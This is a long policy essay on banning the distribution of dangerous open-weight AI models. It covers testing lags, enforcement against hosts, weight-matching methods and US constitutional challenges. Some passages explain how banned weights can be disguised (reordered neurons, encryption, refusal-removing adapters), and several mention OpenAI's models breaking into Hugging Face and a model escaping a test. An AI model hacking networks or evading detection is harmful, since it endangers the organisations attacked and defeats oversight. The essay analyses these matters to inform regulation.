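The estimates disagree partly because they were made at different times, and the gap was wider in 2024. They also depend heavily on the choice of test. In the mock network attack, Kimi K3 was moderately far behind the leading American models. But in NIST's results on a test of exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, it gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

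Researchers also have to choose which dates to measure the lag between. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so open models are further behind the best existing model than behind the best public one. Testing open models only as released may overstate the lag, since users can improve them afterward. For a ban based on hacking abilities, AISI's estimate of four to seven months is the most useful, because it comes from direct tests of those abilities.

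### Closed models as early warning

If closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first, officials will know roughly when to expect it in an open one. They could use the months before then to agree on a test, set the limit and warn the companies whose software is at risk. A shorter lag makes this harder, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare.

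Four to seven months is long enough for hacking tests, which took about three weeks for GLM-5.2 and one week for Kimi K3. A trial like the one with 153 novices would not fit, since it took about eight months from its first session to its published results. Officials who rely on such trials would have to start one well before any closed model seemed dangerous.

The warning can also fail. Open models are sometimes ahead of closed ones. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5 set the record for searching and browsing the web when it was released in January 2026. And a closed developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model may prefer to keep quiet, especially if a finding of danger could end its sales.

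The ban requires a finding about what a particular open model can do, which even a good warning doesn't provide. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after opening its API, and K3.1 Pro's after 12 days. The testers of K3 finished in time, but AISI's comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 appeared about a month after the weights did, too late for the ban to prevent the downloads. Requiring developers to keep a model behind an API for 30 days before publishing its weights would have allowed enough time for the tests of both K3 and GLM-5.2, but not for retraining on the scale of OpenAI's experiment or for a second tester to confirm the results.

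### Does a neutral rule single out open weights?

The ban's wording is the same for open and closed models, but critics can object that in practice it would outlaw open models near the frontier and leave comparable closed models on sale. Whether they are right depends on how the law treats safeguards.

Suppose the limit for hacking ability is the level that Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro reached in AISI's tests. If the ban depends only on a model's abilities, both become illegal, along with every stronger closed model. This rule is strict but treats open and closed models alike. If the law exempts services whose providers prove that their safeguards work, Anthropic could use the exemption for Mythos 5, but Moonshot could not use it for K3.1 Pro because the model's weights are open. If the ban depends only on the danger a model adds to what is already available, K3.1 Pro might remain legal, because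 Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 85.7%.

The second version of the objection is the most sensible of the three, and the critics are largely right about hacking. Constantin reported that K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of programming agents and remained very good at writing exploits even after Moonshot had cut the security material. Nobody has shown how to build an open model that programs as well as the best closed ones but can't hack. The objection is weaker for biology. If the results on small models hold for large ones, a developer could leave out the knowledge needed for weapons and still publish a model that is excellent at everything else.

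A fixed limit would also cover more open models every year. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued, even small open models might reach OpenAI's "High" level. The ban would then apply to models far behind the frontier as well as those close to it.

Open models would also face more tests, because their developers can't keep testers away. Suppose there are ten open and ten closed models, all equally dangerous, and testers examine eight of the open ones but only three of the closed. Even with perfect tests, the ban would remove eight open models and three closed ones. Because this difference comes only from access, a legal right to test closed models would reduce it.

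The unequal treatment of safeguards, by contrast, has a good reason. A filter that the user can delete doesn't protect anybody, so the law shouldn't give developers credit for it. The public loses something when a useful open model disappears, but that is a reason to set the limit high, not to count safeguards that don't work.

The federal safety standards in the SAFE AI Act draft would pose a greater risk to open-weight developers. Even a harmless open model could not meet standards that required its developer to monitor users or be able to withdraw the model, though many open models could meet standards that required only that a model lack certain abilities. Companies that publish weights could also reasonably object to the draft's liability rule, which could make them pay for what a model does after someone else has retrained it. Congress could address that objection by excluding harm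 that results mainly from other people's changes.

Supporters of tiered release think there are better options between banning open weights and allowing them. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers open a model further only as they gather credible evidence that they can control its risks. A model might go first to testers, then to approved institutions, and finally to the public. The paper argues that this would secure open development, and notes that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

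The intermediate steps in tiered release are valuable because they would let a hospital or university get weights that a developer could not legally post online. But the proposal requires the developer to prove that a model is safe, which may be impossible. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A strict version of tiered release could therefore keep more models from the public than the ban would. Lawmakers could avoid this by leaving models legal by default and using the tiers only for those that testers find dangerous, which could then still go to institutions able to keep them secure.

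## Enforcing the ban on copies, hosts and foreign developers

A US order against a dangerous model works best on companies with offices and customers in the United States. That may be enough for a model available only through an API, because the developer and a few partners control every copy. Once the weights are public, anyone who has downloaded them can share them, so the authorities then have to enforce the ban against the sites that store copies, the businesses that run the model and the people who pass it on.

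### Whom an order can reach

| Who | What the law would require | How officials could spot a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Close the API to customers and take down the weights | Try to open an account or download the files |
| A model-sharing site such as Hugging Face | Remove copies and refuse new uploads of them | Search the site and compare its files with the banned ones |
| A cloud company that sells access to the model | Drop the model from its catalogue | Try to buy access |
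| A cloud company that only rents out computers | Act against customers it knows are distributing the model | Follow up complaints and trace the distributor's internet address |
| An app maker | Switch to another model | Check payment records and compare the app's answers with the model's |
| A person who has downloaded the weights | Keep them private | Watch public sites, though private sharing would mostly escape notice |

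A cloud company that lists a banned model in its catalogue is distributing it. If the company only rents out computers and a customer privately runs the model on them, neither is distributing it. To stop private use on rented machines, a legislature would have to add a separate rule against knowingly hosting a banned model. Enforcing that rule would depend on tips, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses but usually can't tell which model is running without inspecting the customer's private work.

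App makers may not know which model they are using, since some buy access through a middleman. Penalising them would be fair only if they keep using a banned model after a warning.

People who downloaded Heron while it was legal could keep it, because the ban covers only distribution. Making possession illegal would turn thousands of companies and researchers into criminals, and officials would still have no practical way to find the copies.

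### Recognising a banned file

The simplest way to recognise a file is by its hash, a short code that a standard formula calculates from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do. Officials could send hosts the hashes of banned files, and the hosts could automatically check every upload against them.

British border officers have tried scanning phones and laptops for known images of child sexual abuse. A scan takes about 15 seconds, according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but it finds only files already in a police database.

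Model weights are much easier to disguise than pictures. Changing one weight out of trillions gives the file a completely different hash. For images, engineers have designed special hashes that change only a little when the picture does. For models, a host could compare the weights themselves:

*similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ √[(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × (b₁² + … + bₙ²)]*

Here the *a*s are weights from the banned model and the *b*s are the weights in the same positions in the uploaded one. If three weights were 0.52, −0.31 and 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.53, −0.30 and 0.07 afterwards, the similarity is about 0.9996, where 1 is a perfect match. Over millions of weights, two models that different companies trained from scratch will usually score close to 0. The host can make the comparison with a sample of a few million weights from the banned model, which can't be used to run it.

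| Upload | Same hash? | Similar weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes |
| Copy that stores each weight less precisely | No | Yes |
| Lightly fine-tuned copy | No | Yes |
| Copy with its neurons reordered | No | Only after somebody undoes the reordering |
| Encrypted copy | No | Impossible to check without the key |
| New model trained on the banned model's answers | No | No |

A person can easily disguise a copy of a banned model by reordering many of its neurons, the units that the weights connect. If each neuron's weights move with it, the model's answers stay the same. A careful host can reverse the reordering, but it has to suspect it first. People can also share an adapter, a small file that holds only the changes made by fine-tuning. An adapter that removes Heron's refusals contains none of Heron's original weights, so a host that checks for those weights won't find a match,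 but the adapter works only for someone who already has Heron.

If a suspect model is available only through an app or an API, investigators can't see its weights, but they can ask it a set of unusual questions and compare its answers with the banned model's. This is weaker evidence than comparing weights, because fine-tuning changes a copy's answers, and a model trained on another's outputs may give similar answers without being a copy.

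A match in the weights shows that a model descends from Heron, but not that it can still break into networks. If the law bans altered copies until testers clear them, the host only has to establish that the model descends from Heron.

### Removal on notice or a duty to search

Under notice and removal, a host has to act only after somebody tells it about a banned file. US copyright law works roughly this way. This approach costs small sites little, because they don't have to inspect every upload. A duty to search would require the host to look for banned files itself.

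Delay matters more for models than for most illegal files, because a criminal who downloads a model once can keep using it for years. Suppose an altered copy of Heron gets 300 downloads a day and the host removes it five days after it appears. By then people have downloaded 1,500 copies, all of which a check at upload could have prevented.

Britain is moving towards requiring websites to search for other kinds of illegal material. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a government press release from November, announced that pornography sites would have to use hash matching to find known abuse images. Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that large platforms would also have to look for uncatalogued abuse images, but only in what users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. The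 maximum fine is 10% of a company's global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

Only the first of those duties would suit the ban. A reviewer can recognise a new abuse image by looking at it, but testing a model for dangerous capabilities can take weeks, so no sharing site could test every upload. The law should therefore require large sites to search for copies and close variants of models already found dangerous, and leave the search for new dangers to testers. Small sites could be required to act only when notified.

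Searching also flags some harmless models by mistake. If a site receives 5,000 models a day and its check wrongly flags one in 1,000, someone will have to review five harmless uploads a day. That is manageable as long as uploaders can appeal.

### Can a ban push open models underground?

Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, has made the usual objection to banning open models. Once a developer publishes the weights, they are "shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the files anyway. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quoted Peng and disagreed with him in Tech Policy Press in August 2026. MacCarthy argued that criminals would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face, or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft,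 and that a US ban can reach all of those. A banned model would then be about as unattractive to ordinary users as other material on the dark web.

Peng is exaggerating the speed for the largest models. Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes. Over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second, a download takes most of a working day:

*2.8 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 22,400 seconds, or about 6 hours*

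A data centre with a connection ten times faster would need less than 40 minutes. Even six hours is far too short for officials to confirm a finding and issue an order, so Peng's main point still holds after the correction.

Peng's word "only" is harder to defend. Many people who might misuse a model live in the United States and lack technical skill, and some would give up if it disappeared from the sites they know. A ban would also stop American companies from selling easy access to it. The Week's *China’s ‘open-weight’ models might be the future* quotes a coalition of 200 smaller technology companies that agreed with Peng. The coalition wrote that restrictions "wouldn’t stop their proliferation" and would weaken American startups. It had a commercial interest in cheap Chinese models, but it could still be right about the copying.

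MacCarthy overstates how much attackers depend on American platforms. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had put them on BitTorrent. Users' computers on that network send each other pieces of a file, so there is no central host that a government could order to remove it. Attackers can also use sharing sites and cloud companies outside the United States.

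MacCarthy points out that governments outlaw child sexual abuse images even though some people break the law, but this comparison should worry supporters of the ban. According to the British factsheet, websites with such images are increasingly common on both the ordinary web and the dark web. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes the images, confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025, 7% more than the year before. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and without the law there might be far more of this material. But decades of enforcement have not confined it to the dark web, even though almost every government wants it gone.

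The ban would therefore achieve more against some dangers than others. MacCarthy's argument is fairly strong for large-scale hacking, because most of the computing power has to come from a business that somebody can regulate. Peng is mostly right about a group that needs only a few answers about a biological weapon.

### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a foreign model near the frontier with public weights, was close to the hardest case for enforcing the ban. When it came out, it ranked fourth on a widely used index of AI models, behind Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

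If the ban had been in force that July and the results NIST published on the 23rd had counted as a confirmed finding, officials would have had four days before Moonshot released the weights. They could have told American sharing sites to refuse the upload and cloud companies not to offer the model, and barred Moonshot from selling API access to Americans. Moonshot could still have published the files from China. Caixin Global (2026) reported that it released the weights late on Monday 27 July, with a technical report and the software needed to run the model.

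An American company would then have lost almost all access to K3. A user in Germany or Brazil would have lost much less, since a US measure applies to American companies and citizens. Notebookcheck notes that many people abroad reach Chinese models through American intermediaries, so they would have needed another way to get the same model. An American criminal could have downloaded K3 from a foreign site but would then have needed somewhere to run it. At one byte per weight, K3 fills the memory of about ten AI chips with 288 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, but anyone with a payment card can try to rent it.

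Moonshot might have ignored the order, since the fines of up to $10 million a day in the July FRONTIER Act would be hard to collect from a company with little property in the United States. But losing every American host would still have hurt Moonshot by slowing the spread of K3. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond the computers Moonshot owns.

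Blocking K3 alone would not have kept users from similar models for long. Three days after K3 appeared, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights that it also planned to publish. Banning that model would have required a new round of testing.

### Banning Chinese models or testing every model

US officials responded to K3 by considering restrictions on Chinese models as a group. They accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 was unlikely to have mattered, since it came out only five weeks before K3. According to Just Security, the measures officials floated included emergency powers over business with the developers, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, and warning letters from intelligence agencies. The year before, according to The Week, the administration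 had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Few hosts would accept that liability for a free model, so the rule could have worked as a ban even if no one had shown that a model was dangerous.

A ban based on nationality is easy to administer because officials don't have to test anything, but it is a poor way to prevent weapons or cyberattacks. It would have removed harmless Chinese models and left on sale the American models that did better than K3 in the simulated network attack. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse the intrusion because a closed American model had refused. Officials would also have to decide whether a Chinese model becomes American when a company in Texas fine-tunes it.

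Just Security proposes giving every model the same tests, which would avoid these problems. The article calls it protectionism to treat Chinese open models as too risky but American ones as safe. China could hardly object to testing in principle, because it already requires developers, foreign or domestic, to show the Cyberspace Administration of China that a model meets the country's content rules before they offer it to the Chinese public.

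The ban could use the same tests after release instead of before it. In either case, writing the same rules for foreign and domestic developers isn't quite enough. If American testers examined every Chinese release and only a few domestic ones, the results would still favour American companies, so the law should require models to be selected for testing by how capable they are and how many users they have. Some worries about foreign models, such as where customers' data goes, have little to do with dangerous capabilities and need separate rules.

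MacCarthy adds that common tests would give Washington something to bargain with, because Chinese companies want American customers. That is true of Moonshot's paid API but less true of free downloads, from which a developer gains influence but no direct revenue.

### Britain's offence for image generators

Britain has already passed a law against supplying certain AI models. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" that is "made or adapted for use for creating" sexual abuse images of children. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both downloadable weights and hosted models. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Managers who consent to a company's offence are guilty too.

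The act treats hosts much as the ban would need to. A site that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it, or blocks access to it, once it does know. Internet providers that merely carry the data are also exempt. People have a defence if they can prove that they had no reason to suspect what they had, or that they received it without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. The offence extends to British nationals and organisations acting abroad, but this extension doesn't cover foreign developers acting abroad.

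The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. The official text still marked it as prospective, and the act's commencement section lets ministers choose the starting date, so there are no prosecutions to show how well it works.

The same act also lets ministers protect testers, who could otherwise commit a crime by checking whether a model produces illegal images. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that existing law blocked companies from such tests or put them at serious legal risk, so developers could not confirm that their safeguards worked. Ministers can now authorise particular testers, set conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. They can also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child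 safety charities would be among those able to test models before release. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it gives testers no defence until ministers make regulations and Parliament approves them.

The British law is a useful precedent for how the ban treats hosts, but a much less useful one for how it treats models. The law covers models according to what somebody made or adapted them to do, whereas the ban depends on what they can do. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose general models offenders misuse. It targets people who, for example, train an ordinary image model on abuse images and sell the result. The nearest equivalent law on hacking would prohibit fine-tuning Heron for ransom attacks but leave the original on sale, even though the original can already break into networks.

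The British offence also avoids the hardest questions about dual use, because nobody outside law enforcement and testing has a good reason to own a generator of child abuse images. Britain can therefore punish possession. The ban should not, because thousands of security teams have good reason to own a model that finds software flaws.

It would be a mistake for legislators to copy the whole testing scheme for the ban. Under the scheme, ministers choose who may test and can withdraw permission. That is reasonable when the test itself creates illegal images, but testing Heron on a mock network is already legal in most circumstances. A general requirement for ministerial permission would shut out uninvited testers, on whom the ban depends, and would let a government protect a favoured company by refusing to authorise its critics. Requiring permission makes more sense for a few extreme experiments,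 such as retraining a model to be as good as possible at designing weapons.

### Talks with China and shared testing

MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach foreign companies and computers, so he proposes cooperation, above all with China. The two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to begin new talks on AI safety. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought Washington could at least learn about China's progress and weaknesses from the talks.

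In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The two sides then proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). By the end of the month they had agreed to open a communication channel and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round set for November (Slashdot, 2026, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, citing Reuters).

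These steps would help the two governments handle an accident, such as a model that escapes a test and attacks a foreign network. They would not require Moonshot to delay a release or let American testers examine a model first. A limit on releases would hurt China more than the United States. Chinese companies lead in open models, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing using open-source AI to win over other countries. China would probably accept a limit only for dangers that threaten it too. A freely available model that can attack small companies' networks might qualify, since it can attack Chinese companies as easily as American ones.

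Just Security suggests that a neutral international agency test models from every country and that governments agree to accept its results. The agency would need deep access to the most valuable models in both countries, and neither government seems ready to allow that.

Allies have made much more progress on shared testing. The British and American institutes examined K3 together before its weights came out, though neither could block the release. Allied governments could agree that a finding confirmed by both institutes is enough evidence for an order in each country. The European Commission can already require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. If it acted on the same evidence, a company like Moonshot would face losing its American, British and European hosts at about the same time. That would give the company a stronger reason to wait for the test results than any one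 country could.

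## Whether US courts would uphold the ban

A developer barred from distributing a major product would almost certainly sue. Its best argument would probably be that the ban violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". If a model's weights or answers count as speech, judges would examine the ban much more strictly than an ordinary product recall.

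### Prior restraint and levels of scrutiny

American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and lawyers have since treated those words as the test for prior restraints.

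Courts rarely let the government block publication in advance. In 1979, however, a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

The ban usually takes effect after a model's release, but it could still be a prior restraint. *The New York Times* had already printed three instalments of the Pentagon Papers when a judge first ordered it to stop. The order was still a prior restraint because it blocked publication of the rest.

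When a law burdens speech in other ways, or doesn't burden it at all, judges choose among three levels of scrutiny.

| Level | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law restricts business, not speech | A legitimate aim and a reasonable link between the law and that aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech, but not because of its content | An important aim that the law substantially advances |
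| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts speech because of its content | A compelling aim and a law narrowly tailored to it |

The ban would easily survive rational basis review. Under strict scrutiny the result would depend on the danger, the evidence and the drafting.

### Is distributing weights speech?

The leading cases concern source code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code and a paper about it. Export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, and the State Department refused permission for both. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs, and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion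 to rehear the case, and the government settled. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though judges still cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged similar export rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. The judges said courts should apply intermediate scrutiny to take into account what the code does. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

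The legal scholar Orin Kerr thought the reasoning in *Junger* would treat too many things as speech. Handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, uses Kerr's example to argue that code is speech only when people use it much as they use language. Engineers read source code, but nobody can learn what billions of weights mean by reading them, and the weights are mainly used to make a computer do something.

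Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also expect courts to protect the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write, discuss and teach, but not the weights that training produces. They liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it in *Bernstein*. This overstates the ruling, because the judges expressed no opinion on object code, having been given no evidence of its expressive uses. The paper also has a retitled version, Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. On its page for that version, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, describes the analysis as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

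The strongest contrary argument almost exactly reverses their conclusion. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, contends that algorithms are the functional part of an AI system and that weights are closer to pure speech. The argument has three steps:

1. A language model's weights are data that represent a huge collection of human writing.
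2. Developers choose what goes into that collection and how much each part counts, as the editor of an anthology does. In 2024 the Supreme Court wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, and Paradis sees no reason to treat the curation of a model differently.
3. It doesn't matter that people can't read the result. Nobody can read the pits on a CD either, and the First Amendment still protects the music.

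Paradis adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Laws aimed at the size, development or spread of language models should therefore face strict scrutiny, while laws on algorithms would usually face a less strict test.

The point about editing is strong, because a law that banned a model for its political slant would clearly restrict speech, even if people can't read the file. The CD comparison is weaker, because a CD player returns the song somebody recorded, whereas a model like Heron can write and run an attack that appears nowhere in its training data. The reason for the restriction also matters. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that a safety law restricts weights for what they do, not what they express.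 Their argument is the better one for a ban triggered by hacking ability.

The argument that a ban regulates conduct rather than speech is less convincing for biology than for hacking. The biological danger usually lies in words that a person reads and follows, which look much more like speech than a computer break-in does. Courts have been fairly tolerant of laws against spreading criminal instructions, such as those for making drugs or hiring a killer, so a ban triggered by biological danger could still survive. But it may be harder to defend in court than a ban triggered by hacking ability, even though biology is where banning open weights makes the most sense.

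### What the gun-file case adds

The most recent appeals court ruling on code is the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who aren't licensed manufacturers. In February the court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Anyone claiming the protection has to show that the particular use is expressive. Defense Distributed lost because it hadn't given enough detail about its files.

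Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. A developer would need evidence that people use its weights to communicate. The best evidence would probably be that researchers who study the inner workings of open models send each other altered copies to check results, which resembles the peer review that helped Bernstein. This evidence would help a researcher more than a company that publishes weights mainly for customers to run.

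Scholars and advocacy groups disagree about how the First Amendment applies to limits on open models. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) classifies distributing weights as conduct. In its comments to NTIA, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) warned that the government may have to tailor any limits on open models to the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute (2024) went further in its *Public Interest Comment*, saying that the amendment constrains limits on both publishing and using open models.

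### Users' rights and the API

Even if weights aren't speech, the people who use a model may have rights of their own. Rozenshtein concedes that the government couldn't ban a video game merely because its object code is unreadable. But he argues that limiting the distribution of weights leaves most people unaffected, since they use models over the internet. This ban would also close the API, so the government couldn't use that argument for a banned model. It could still argue that users can turn to hundreds of other models, but that argument is much weaker for a security researcher who needs the banned ability than for someone writing a novel.

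The strength of users' rights depends partly on whether a model's answers are protected speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that they aren't, and that treating them as protected speech threatens necessary safety laws. Mark and Scher argue that a person who writes with a model's help is still speaking, but that the model itself has no speech rights. According to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026), the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that a model's output is speech, and the case then settled.

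### The protections courts require

Mark and Scher also consider what would happen if the First Amendment did apply to model weights. They conclude that a licensing scheme for open releases and API access would then be an administrative prior restraint, a rule that makes speech wait for an official's permission, as film censorship once did. Courts accept such rules if they include four protections. A rule that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, without regard to content, doesn't need these protections.

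The table compares two measures against those protections: the July FRONTIER Act and the automatic version of the ban, in which a finding takes effect without an official's approval.

| Protection | Automatic ban | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Missing if the law says only "dangerous capabilities" | Mostly present, with figures for deaths and damage but a loose meaning of "imminent" |
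| A prompt decision | Fast, but no official decides anything | Present, since a provisional order lapses after 45 days |
| Review by a court | Missing unless Congress adds it | Partial, because at first a court can hear only constitutional claims |
| Burden on the government | Testers have to show the danger, but the developer then has to overturn their finding | Present at the hearing, weaker in court |

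An automatic ban would be very hard to defend in court. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban anything, but distributors stopped selling the books. Publishers got no hearing, and no judge reviewed the lists. Under an automatic ban, a tester would have more power than that commission did, because its published finding would oblige every host to delete the model.

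The FRONTIER Act's procedure is much better, but it might be too slow. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court let customs officers hold pictures they thought obscene only if the government went to court within 14 days and the trial court ruled within another 60. Under the July bill, a developer could wait 45 days before any court considered whether its model was actually dangerous. If weights are speech, judges might well require faster review.

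### Is the ban easier to defend than an approval regime?

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would have required government permits for the most capable AI systems. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2024) replied that Cato raises false alarms about every bill, and wished for critics who would say which laws a court would actually strike down.

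That is a complaint about Duffield's reliability and doesn't answer the legal point. Mowshowitz's own reading of the bill partly supports Duffield. Developers would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment. Officials would have scored each application on factors including the applicant's reputation, and the bill left most of the criteria open. Mowshowitz worried that a company could follow every rule and still lose its permit because officials disliked it. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that a licensing law can't give officials that much discretion over speech.

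Mark and Scher's better reply is that permits are lawful if the law has clear criteria, deadlines and review. So Duffield's argument is good against that bill but not against every approval regime.

The ban avoids much of the First Amendment problem because developers need no permission to speak, officials don't rate anyone's reputation, and the government acts only when it has evidence about a particular model. That evidence would help most under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups peaceful legal training, without proof that either group involved was about to attack. Mark and Scher think a court could treat help with biological weapons similarly but might find loss of control too speculative. They wrote that in 2025, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which made loss of control less speculative.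 A confirmed finding about a particular model would make any danger less speculative still.

An approval regime is easier to defend in other respects. Mark and Scher warn that an outright prohibition is closer than a regular permit process to the classic kind of prior restraint, as in the Pentagon Papers case. The ban also covers only models that somebody has tested. A developer could argue that the law isn't narrowly tailored if an equally dangerous rival model stays on sale, or if the banned weights are already on thousands of computers. Much the same problem ended the *Progressive* case. The Supreme Court doesn't require perfect tailoring, but a ban that clearly fails to reduce the danger would be hard to justify.

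Banning a model only after testers find it dangerous probably makes the law easier to defend under the First Amendment, provided an official and then a judge review the finding. But it makes the law harder to defend under the constitutional right to a fair hearing, because the developer loses a product it was already selling lawfully.

### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's ban on files that "may be used" to print a gun was vague, since a skilled programmer can use a file that is useless to someone else. The Third Circuit disagreed because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, and a statute isn't vague just because the answer is sometimes hard to find.

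Whether a model "can complete this attack on this network without human help" is a question of fact too. Whether it "has dangerous capabilities" isn't, unless the statute defines the phrase, and a catch-all for other grave harms would be even harder to defend. Unlike with most criminal laws, nobody can break the ban until a finding identifies a specific model, so developers and hosts would know exactly which file to remove. It is less clear whether the ban covers altered copies, so the law should punish only people who know that a model descends from a banned one. A pending Eighth Circuit case may affect that choice. The court is reviewing a Minnesota law on AI tools that make fake nude images, which imposes liability regardless of what the company knew or intended. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that the ruling may settle what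 state of mind such laws must require.

### Private testers with public power

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a requirement that is usually easy to meet. Courts are stricter when the power goes to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission could approve or change them. It applied similar reasoning in 2025, when it upheld a telephone subsidy fund whose private administrator works under a federal agency.

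The automatic ban looks more like the first coal law, particularly if a rival can pay for the test. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary decides, so a challenge on this ground would probably fail. A legislature that wants to give findings more weight could have the agency presume that a confirmed finding is correct, as long as the agency can still reject the finding.

### Fair hearings and secret evidence

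The Constitution also forbids the government to take property without due process of law. To decide how much process a company is due, courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. A developer has a large interest in its main product. The risk of a mistake depends on the test, so the requirement for a second tester could help the ban survive a due process challenge as well as make the findings more reliable.

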